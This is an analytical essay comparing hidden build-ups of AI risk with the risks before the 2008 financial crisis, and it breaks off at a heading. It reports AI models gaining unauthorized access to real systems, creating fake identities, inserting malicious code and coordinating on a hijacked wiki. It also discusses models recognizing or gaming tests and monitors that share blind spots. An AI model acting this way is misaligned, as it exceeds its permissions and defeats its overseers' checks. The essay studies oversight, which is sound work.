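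Regulators wanted the leverage ratio to be a backstop again, because it discourages banks from holding government bonds when it is the strictest rule they face. The change should help banks buy Treasury bonds in a panic like the one in March 2020. Greg Baer, head of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, says the change leaves them "exceedingly well capitalized", in a statement quoted in FindKnowDo's *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements*. Fed governor Michael Barr objected that it removes capital from the subsidiaries that hold insured deposits, which exposes the insurance fund to larger losses. The Fed's board approved the change 5 to 2, according to *U.S. Regulators Finalize eSLR Recalibration for Big Banks, Effective 2026* on the news aggregator Particle.news.

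The last part of Basel III is close to adoption in a much softer form. The 2023 version would have raised capital requirements by 16 percent, but the March 2026 version would lower them by about 5 percent, according to *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), from the Chinese financial portal 中财网. Deloitte's *US Basel III endgame 2026* (2026) attributes the reduction to lower risk weights, less cautious methods, and lower buffers and surcharges. Debevoise (2026) explains that the full new method would apply only to banks in the top two categories. As of early December, the Fed had not held its final vote.

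Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, says that finishing the rules will let banks plan ahead and will tie capital more closely to risk. The 2023 proposal had weaknesses, and even the regulators who proposed it scaled it back in 2024. But banks' losses between 2023 and 2026 do not explain why the proposals went from a 16 percent increase in required capital to a 5 percent decrease. The one large shock of the period, the bank failures of March 2023, was a reason to require more capital.

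The size thresholds may move again too. Bowman told Congress on December 1 that the Fed is working on a plan to update its fixed dollar thresholds every five years, because inflation and economic growth can bring a bank under stricter rules even when its relative size and risk have not changed. EconoTimes reports that some of the figures are forty years old. Banks hope that regulators will also index the triggers for tougher capital rules to economic growth, according to *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026). Indexing is sensible and might reduce the pressure for large jumps like the one in 2018, but it would also lock in whatever starting figure regulators choose.

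Changes to supervision have attracted less attention than changes to capital, though supervision was the greater weakness at SVB. On August 27, 2026, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far they may look back (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The agencies want examiners to spend less time on process and paperwork (Law360, *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*). The Fed, which supervised SVB, had given its examiners similar instructions in late 2025.

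SVB's history partly supports this approach. Examiners wrote dozens of findings about the bank but issued none about interest rate risk until November 2022. A team told to look for whatever could sink the bank might have started with that risk. But many of the early signs at SVB were process problems, such as an unreliable model and a board that did not get the information it needed. These became large financial risks only when rates rose, when little time was left to fix them. Examiners who need stronger evidence before they criticize a bank will also tend to act later, and acting late was already the problem in 2022. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked regulators to scrap the new limits, arguing that they could hinder oversight of growing risks from AI.

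The Fed has also changed how it rates large banks. In June 2026 it reported that about 80 percent of banks with more than $100 billion in assets were "well managed", a sharp increase from 2024 (Campbell, 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). Part of the increase comes from a new definition. The Fed grades each bank on capital, liquidity and governance. A bank deficient in any one of these used to lose its "well managed" status, and with it some freedom to buy other companies. Now it can keep that status with one deficient grade, unless that grade is the lowest possible. Bowman had argued that the old system made too many banks with plenty of capital and liquidity look badly run.

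In August 2022, seven months before it failed, SVB had satisfactory grades for capital and liquidity and the milder of the two deficient grades for governance. Under the new definition, it would have counted as well managed.

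## Could AI risk build up unseen in the same way?

Before 2008, some of the risk in the financial system went unmeasured, firms knew about some of it but didn't disclose it, and much of the rest was public but few people took it seriously. AI risk could stay hidden in all of these ways, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Misalignment that tests may miss

Nobody can look up an AI model's aims the way an accountant can count a bank's bonds. Developers instead put the model in test situations, watch for harmful behaviour and infer how it will act elsewhere. A developer that runs 10,000 realistic tests and sees no sabotage can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If its staff give the model a million tasks a day, a rate just below that limit would still mean almost 300 acts of sabotage a day. The calculation also assumes that the model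 behaves the same way at work as in tests, which may be false because models sometimes recognize a test.

Developers try to get around this by combining several kinds of evidence. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argued that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm and that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely. It based the second claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, details of how it trained its current models, and tests of the finished models. It conceded that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed, and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

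Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. A cybersecurity blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the company had found a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low in July. They based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher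 risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. METR worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR's reasons for agreeing matter more than its agreement. A supervisor who calls a bank safe because it is too small to do much damage has to reassess it when it grows, and SVB's deposits tripled in two years. AI capabilities are growing faster than that. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it more than doubled between July and early December.

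Even behaviour that a developer has on record can go unnoticed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in an outside partner's test setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, the company found a fourth case, from January.

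### What the companies know first

Bear Stearns knew its leverage in the middle of a quarter, while investors saw only the figure at the end. AI developers have a similar advantage over outsiders because they use new models before releasing them, and never release some of them. Anthropic's August report describes an unreleased "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was using it heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data, and had no plans to release it. Mehta notes that rules for AI products mostly apply on release, so these internal uses are among the least regulated.

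On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the companies' internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Some people wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back even when this costs it money.

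The gap in capability is easy to believe because the companies have shown some of it in public. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The claim about control is harder to check because it rests on what anonymous employees say. They may be too worried, but few other people are in a position to know. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September as saying that more senior employees are more concerned. If so, AI companies differ from the banks of 2007, where the people at the top were often unaware of the risks.

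Outside evaluators see some of the evidence, but the company can limit what they publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. That commercial concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

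Companies can also delay disclosing bad news. In one incident, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together. Moody (2026) wrote in September, a few days after the incident became public, that OpenAI seemed to have known about it for many months.

### Dependence in plain view

House prices and household debt were public in 2005, and most people read them as signs of prosperity. Dependence on AI can also be read in two ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts an exchange between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a critic, Nathan Calvin. One of Calvin's complaints was that Claude now leads 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei regarded this as ordinary business.

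In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh explains how smaller harms from AI could add up to a catastrophe. In the familiar story, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, a very powerful AI system causes a sudden disaster. Accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance and economic disruption. These gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed brings it down.

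Small losses wear down a bank's capital in the same way. But the theory has two weaknesses: there is no measure of a society's resilience comparable to a bank's capital ratio, and societies repair damage between shocks, so the harms may not add up.

Jan Kulveit and five co-authors describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions have less reason to look after people, and strikes and other forms of pressure become less effective. The changes also reinforce each other, for example when companies that earn most of their money from AI use that money to influence the law. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Each employer or ministry that replaces people with AI may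 be acting sensibly, and one that refuses may fall behind its rivals, much as a cautious bank lost business in 2006.

The argument leaves out that voters could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds while they still have the power to do so, and that people have kept political rights through earlier waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that earlier machines still needed people to run them. That is a real difference, but the theory includes no threshold for how much work AI would have to take over before people lost control, so it is hard to test.

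Calm periods could speed up this dependence, just as they encouraged borrowing before 2008. Suppose an AI agent does serious damage once in every 100,000 tasks. A company that gives it 1,000 tasks a month has an 89 percent chance of getting through a year without serious damage. If the company takes that year as proof of safety and gives the same agent a million tasks a month, it should expect ten such failures every month.

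### Ten monitors with the same blind spot

Ten banks that hold the same kind of mortgage can fail together, and so can ten products built on the same AI model. If an update introduces a new flaw, every hospital, software firm or bank that uses the model may get the flaw on the same day. Switching to another developer's model helps only if that model has different flaws.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and three co-authors tested whether different models make the same mistakes. They compared more than 350 language models, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, where each question had four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Models from the same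 company tended to make more similar mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them on different designs.

Some of this agreement is harmless. Certain wrong answers are tempting to almost anyone, and when the official answer is mistaken, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. The study also provides little direct evidence about sabotage or security. But a second paper from 2025, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, used a measure that adjusts for accuracy and also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. When models graded other models' answers, they favoured models similar to themselves.

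AI models may share flaws because developers train them on much of the same internet text, use similar methods, and train models on the output of other models. In a 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues set up one model to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. The effect appeared when both models had started from the same base model, so a developer that uses one model to generate training data for the next could pass on a flaw without anyone seeing it in the data.

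The flaw can also lie outside the models. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same partner.

This matters most when companies use AI monitors to check other AI systems. Suppose each monitor catches 90 percent of dangerous actions. If the monitors fail independently, the chance that all of them miss an action quickly approaches zero as more are added. Now suppose that 5 percent of dangerous actions are of a kind no monitor can recognize, and that each monitor independently misses about 5.3 percent of the rest. Each monitor still catches 90 percent overall.

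| Number of monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.0% |

Someone who tested the monitors one at a time would get the same results in both cases, like the ten inspectors who each examined one bank. When the monitors share a blind spot, the last seven add almost nothing. Adding a much cruder check that misses half of all dangerous actions, but for unrelated reasons, would cut the 5 percent to 2.5 percent.

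Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how this could matter. After finding the fourth case, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other cases as severe. But if Claude tends to treat some harmful action as acceptable while carrying out a task, it may also do so while reviewing a transcript. METR's planned review of the incidents is therefore more useful than another review by a similar model.

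### The case that failures show themselves early

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give good reasons to doubt a hidden build-up in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations need time to change how they work and are especially careful where mistakes are dangerous. An AI system would have to work reliably in less important settings before anyone trusted it with critical decisions, so people would usually find its faults, including any tendency to deceive, while they were still easy to fix. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about slow harms such as growing inequality and the decline of the free press, and think these matter more than the catastrophic risks if AI is a normal technology.

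Much of what happened in 2026 supports them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during security testing, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. These were serious failures, but they happened in tests and fell far short of a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's own incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both flaws in the reports it publishes with its models.

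AI developers also have far more failures to learn from than bank supervisors do. Systemic banking crises are rare, whereas users and researchers find faults in AI models every day, and many researchers build careers on finding them. This is probably AI's biggest advantage over finance, and it makes a long, completely unseen build-up of risk less likely.

But early signs are useful only if somebody acts on them. Anthropic had described the two flaws before the incidents, and the flaws still contributed to them. The price of subprime risk had also been rising for months before the panic of August 2007. A good record in less important settings can also mislead, as years of few defaults on mortgage bonds did.

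Developers also fix the faults they can see, so the ones that remain are more likely to be the kind that tests miss. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that when a model scores well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether its training has merely taught it to game them. Cotra also points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

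Wide use exposes a model's faults, so if companies keep their strongest models internal, as some employees want, fewer outsiders will be able to find the faults in those models. Keeping a dangerous model from the public may still be the right choice, but it would weaken one of the best reasons to expect early warning of problems.

### What would tell the two views apart?

A year without serious incidents would prove little about whether AI models are safe, because it could also mean that nobody had found the problem yet. Better behaviour in tests is ambiguous too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, which took most of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have been aware that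 they were being evaluated.

Blind tests with planted flaws are more informative. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. If auditors kept finding nearly all planted flaws as models became more capable, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so repeated failures would tell us more than repeated successes.

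How long incidents go undiscovered is another clue. Anthropic took seven months to find the January incident. There is less reason to fear a hidden build-up if that delay shrinks and wider searches by outsiders find nothing worse. There is more reason if those searches keep finding older and more serious cases, or if a severe failure occurs with no smaller ones before it.

Organizations could test their dependence on AI by going without it for a week. If staff could still do the essential work and managers could still check it, the organization could stop using AI when something went wrong. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would look stronger if fewer organizations passed the test each year while most people still saw nothing to worry about.

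## What do financial authorities see in AI now?

Central banks already monitor AI for the harm it could do to finance. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of England each published a financial stability review that gave AI a prominent place. They considered whether AI could stop banks and markets from working, and most of the ways they described this happening don't require an AI system to misbehave.

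This danger is different from a catastrophe caused by an AI system. A financial crisis could start because AI earns less than investors hoped, while people who fear a catastrophe mostly worry that AI will become too capable. News of slower progress would therefore make a financial crisis more likely and a catastrophe less likely.

In December 2025 the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU's rough counterpart to FSOC, published *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report by its scientific advisers (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues). The advisers argue that AI mainly amplifies existing weaknesses in finance, such as leverage, shared exposures and services that nobody can quickly replace. The official warnings of 2026 largely fit that description. They concern dependence on a few suppliers, models that trade alike, cyberattacks, and the debt that pays for data centres.

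### A few suppliers

Suppose one bank uses an AI supplier to score loans, a second uses it to detect fraud, and a third uses it to answer customers. Each bank's supervisor sees a different use and a different risk, but all three banks lose the service at the same time if the supplier fails. The ECB published Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026) on this subject as a special feature with its review. The feature found that the same technology can expose firms to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

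There is little data on this dependence. In a 2024 survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the three most frequently named model suppliers accounted for 44 percent of all mentions, up from 18 percent two years earlier. Supervisors need to know how much of a bank's work would stop if one supplier failed, which a count of mentions doesn't show.

Ordinary outages give some idea of what happens when a shared supplier fails. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted hundreds of services for much of a day, including several British banks' apps. Customers were annoyed, but no bank came close to failing. A longer outage could be worse, especially if banks no longer had the staff and older software to do the work themselves.

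### Models that trade alike

Fed governor Michael Barr discussed how AI could affect financial stability in a speech in Milan on November 16, published as *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026). It was his fourth speech on AI in a year. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports his warning that traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data could react to news in similar ways.

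Suppose 100 funds each hold $1 billion of the same bonds and sell a tenth of them when their model signals danger, which each model does on one day in 20. If the models work independently, about five funds sell on a typical day, and the market has to absorb $0.5 billion. If all the funds use the same model, they sell just as much on average, but they all sell on the same day, when the market has to absorb $10 billion.

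*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, offers some evidence on the other side. They repeated a laboratory experiment on herding, using language models instead of people. The models copied other traders less often than people had and relied more on their own information. This is reassuring about imitation, but it doesn't settle Barr's worry, because identical models can reach the same conclusion without copying anyone. The research on correlated errors between models makes that quite plausible.

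For now, the danger lies mostly in the future. Barr said that it was not yet common for traders to let generative AI, the kind that produces text and other content, trade on its own.

He also expects AI agents to speed up bank runs. An agent that manages a household's money could notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move the deposit at once. Even insured deposits could become less stable, because agents could still move them for a better rate. If agents moved 30 percent of insured household deposits in a month, instead of the 5 percent regulators assume, the liquidity coverage ratio of the bank in the earlier example would drop from 150 to 92 percent, below the minimum. Large banks have already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without authorization the banks could verify.

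### Cyberattacks on a system under strain

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, told the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors in an August letter that the cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the financial system. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that security agencies think AI could make it faster and cheaper to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Many financial firms share the same software and suppliers, so an attacker who finds one weakness might be able to hit several firms at once. Bailey asked firms to prepare for this and to be able to rebuild their systems and data from scratch.

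The evidence so far is mixed. Software companies such as Microsoft have issued more security fixes, which suggests that people are finding more flaws. But by the start of September nobody had observed widespread attacks exploiting the newly disclosed flaws.

Jon Danielsson, Morgane Fouché and Robert Macrae argued in *Cyber risk as systemic risk* (2016) that almost all cyber risk is microprudential, meaning that it threatens individual institutions rather than the whole financial system. To cause a systemic crisis, an attack would have to coincide with other events that had already shaken confidence in the system. They thought that only large states had the resources to manage this, and that such states could do the damage more easily by financial means.

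The ransomware attack on the American arm of the Chinese bank ICBC in November 2023 supports them. The unit could not settle its trades in US government bonds normally and for a time owed another bank $9 billion, far more than its capital. Its parent sent money, and the bond market kept working. The same attack in March 2020, when dealers were already struggling to absorb sales of those bonds, might have seriously disrupted the market.

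The part of the argument about resources holds up less well now, because attacks take fewer resources and more people can attempt them. An attacker also doesn't need perfect timing if the system stays fragile for months. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes government bond yields near their highest in two decades in several countries, heavy borrowing by hedge funds and repeated swings in expectations about AI profits. It warns that several weaknesses could cause trouble at the same time.

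Some attacks could cause the loss of confidence directly. Britain's National Risk Register includes a scenario in which attackers overwrite the data of financial institutions. Restoring the systems could take years, and customers who no longer trusted their account balances might rush to withdraw their money.

Here the financial worry overlaps with the fear of misaligned AI. Barr mentioned rogue agents as well as human attackers, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), and the Bank of England noted that recent incidents had shown how hard AI agents are to control. An agent that broke into a payment system against its developer's wishes would be both a financial threat and a case of misaligned AI. Even then, financial authorities would mainly be equipped to limit the damage to payments and could do little about the agent.

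### Three trillion dollars of promises

The authorities have their best data on the money behind AI. Until recently, large technology companies paid for their data centres mostly out of profits. In 2026 they borrowed heavily, and the Fed's November report has a section on this that none of its previous five editions had. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, and EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) give the main figures:

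| Measure | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing in 2023 | 130 |
| Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, to October | more than 680 |
| Public debt outstanding for advanced computing | more than 1,100 |
| Seven large companies: leases signed but not yet begun | more than 1,000 |
| The same seven: purchase contracts and guarantees | more than 2,000 |
| Largest US banks' exposure to firms involved | close to 1,000 |

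The seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Their leases, contracts and guarantees come to more than $3 trillion and don't count as debt on their balance sheets.

Suppose a start-up borrows $8 billion to buy AI chips and pledges the chips as security. The chipmaker guarantees to the lender that they will still be worth $5 billion in three years. If the start-up then defaults and the chips sell for only $2 billion, the chipmaker owes the lender $3 billion. This would probably happen when demand for AI was weak and the chipmaker's own sales were falling. AIG was in a similar position in 2008, because its contracts required it to hand over cash just as its other mortgage investments were losing value.

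The $3 trillion is the most the companies could owe, not a forecast of losses, and the Fed did not discount payments due far in the future. A 15-year lease at $1 billion a year counts as $15 billion, though at 5 percent interest those payments are worth about $10.4 billion today. The company also gets the use of a data centre in return. Accounting rules already require companies to disclose most such commitments in the notes to their accounts. The Fed added them up across companies, which nobody did in time for the off-balance-sheet vehicles of 2007. The Fed still could not fully measure the loans that private funds make.

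The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes the real demand for AI hard to gauge. For example, if a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI start-up that spends the money on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, though no outside customer has paid for anything yet. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), Barr said that large cloud companies and chipmakers hold more than $100 billion of such investments.

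Barr was less worried about direct losses, because the debt is still limited and the largest banks have plenty of capital. The stress test gives a sense of scale. If the banks lost 10 percent of everything they have at stake here, that would be about $100 billion, a seventh of the hypothetical losses they withstood in the 2026 test. (His reassurance does depend on capital requirements that the Fed is about to lower.)

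The more vulnerable institutions are outside the banks. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the debt. Hedge funds' leverage is the highest since the Fed's data begin in 2013, according to 樊's (2026) Chinese summary of the Fed's report, *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网*. If AI shares fell sharply, leveraged funds might have to sell quickly, pushing prices down further. The ECB makes a similar point about Europe, where banks have little direct exposure to AI but have close ties to funds that are exposed.

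### Did the authorities foresee the autumn's falls?

AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent and ended about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Technology shares also fell sharply when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, according to 이 (2026) in *AI발 금융위험 경고한 미연준, 17일 엔비디아 첫 시험대*.

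In October 2025 the Bank of England said that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased, and pointed to the prices of AI companies. A month later, 30 percent of the market participants in a Fed survey named AI as a possible shock. According to *Fed survey* (2025), from the accountants' association WICPA, the Fed explained that a change in sentiment could bring "large losses". The share naming AI rose to 50 percent in the spring of 2026 and to 87 percent, or 20 of 23 people, in September and October.

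The authorities identified a real weakness, and the concerns they listed included the worries about debt and returns that investors had in November. But they did not predict when prices would fall or how far. The Nasdaq was at about 23,000 when the Fed published its 2025 survey. After falling again on December 4, 2026, it was at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). Someone who sold on the day the survey came out would have missed a gain of about 5 percent, even after the falls. The survey also records the opinions of people in the market, not the Fed's own forecast. The Fed published its most specific warning, on the $3 trillion, eight days after the November 5 drop.

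It is fairer, though, to judge central banks on their prediction that trouble in AI could spread than on their ability to forecast share prices, because their job is to keep a fall in prices from stopping payments and lending. Trouble has not spread so far. The Bank of England found that spillovers between markets had been limited and that the British financial system had held up. But the autumn provided little evidence about whether the authorities are right about contagion, because the financing chains they worry about have not yet faced a wave of defaults.

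### What can they do about an AI company?

Financial authorities have much more power over banks that depend on AI than over the companies that supply it. They can make banks prepare backup plans, put them through harsher tests and require them to hold more capital. The ECB wants to keep existing capital buffers and limits on borrowers in place, according to EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026). The Fed's staff have begun to model scenarios ranging from an AI boom to an AI disappointment.

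The European Union has gone furthest. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, in effect since January 2025, European regulators can label a technology supplier critical to finance. Their first list, published that November, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Regulators can inspect a listed company and demand documents. If it refuses, they can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day it holds out, for at most six months. A supplier with revenue of $73 billion a year would risk a fine of up to $2 million a day.

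The supplier does not have to follow the regulators' advice on reducing risks. If it declines, a national supervisor can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service. This threat weakens as banks become more dependent on the supplier, because cutting them off from a supplier they cannot replace would cause the disruption the law is supposed to prevent.

Britain passed a similar law in 2023 that lets regulators set binding rules for suppliers, but only those the Treasury has designated. The Treasury had designated none by January 2026, when a parliamentary committee urged it to designate the important AI and cloud companies by the end of the year. The committee also wanted regulators to run stress tests built around AI.

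In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets bank regulators examine the work a supplier does for a bank. FSOC can designate only financial companies, so it cannot designate an ordinary AI developer. In 2019, two members of Congress asked it to use its separate power over payment and clearing systems to designate the large cloud companies, but it never did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced FSOC's AI working group in December 2025. The group is supposed to look for ways AI can make finance more resilient and to monitor the risks. Like FSOC itself, it cannot write rules for AI developers.

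All these powers concern the services that financial firms buy. A supervisor can ask whether a model will be available tomorrow and whether the bank could manage without it. Bank supervisors have neither the authority nor the staff to check a model for unwanted aims before its developer starts using it internally. Bailey's August letter warned that many countries still lack safeguards for how companies develop and release advanced models, and it asked governments to prioritize closing those gaps.

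## What would oversight of the whole AI sector look like?

Financial authorities can examine how banks use AI, but no authority is responsible for overseeing AI developers as a group. Parts of a system for this already exist, but most cover one model or one company at a time, and the parts that would combine the information are still proposals.

| Financial tool | Closest AI counterpart | Status in December 2026 |
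|---|---|---|
| Designation | EU label for models with "systemic risk" | In force |
| Resident bank examiners | Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary |
| Regular reports to supervisors | Incident reports under state laws | In force in California; from January 2027 in New York and Illinois |
| Independent audits | Yearly audits under Illinois law | From 2028 |
| Capital buffers | Mehta's safety buffers | Proposed |
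| Credit gap and countercyclical buffer | Mehta's surge index; OpenAI's capability limits | Proposed |
| Stress tests | Emergency exercises involving several developers | Proposed |
| Living wills | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model | Proposed; some companies made partial pledges |
| A data office for the whole system | None | Missing; Mehta proposes a clearinghouse |

### Which models count as systemic?

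The European Union's AI Act comes closest to designation. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also label a model below that threshold, for example because many businesses use it. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold should not be labelled. Developers of labelled models must evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

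The Act uses "systemic risk" more loosely than financial regulators do, to mean serious and potentially widespread harm from a very capable model. A model can pose such a risk without any connection to other models. Each developer tests its own models, so five developers could all comply while their models shared a weakness that none of them had looked for. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, as Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold did. The hypothetical model in Mehta's paper took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, thirty times the European threshold.

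Mehta would label companies instead. A "Systemically Important AI Institution" would face stricter requirements because of its models' capabilities, its share of the world's computing power or the number of other systems that depend on it. The label would also cover models that a company uses only internally, most of which fall outside the European law.

Mendonca and Baily make a narrower proposal. They want regulators to identify the AI providers, cloud platforms and chipmakers that banks cannot do without. These companies would have to show that they have spare capacity and that customers could switch to a rival, and banks would face limits on how far they could rely on one provider. These measures would soften the effects of an outage but do little about a model with unwanted aims, because a backup copy would have the same aims.

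### Examiners inside the companies

Bank supervisors keep staff at the largest banks all year. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

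OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Bank examiners can legally demand documents and order a bank to change, but they usually keep their findings secret. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can publish much of what they find, but they cannot order the companies to do anything. They are also there by invitation, which the companies could withdraw if the findings became uncomfortable.

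Access is also not enough by itself. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings about it. But METR now works inside two rival companies, and no government body has a comparable view. METR could notice a weakness the companies share if its confidentiality terms let it compare what it learns.

### What developers must report

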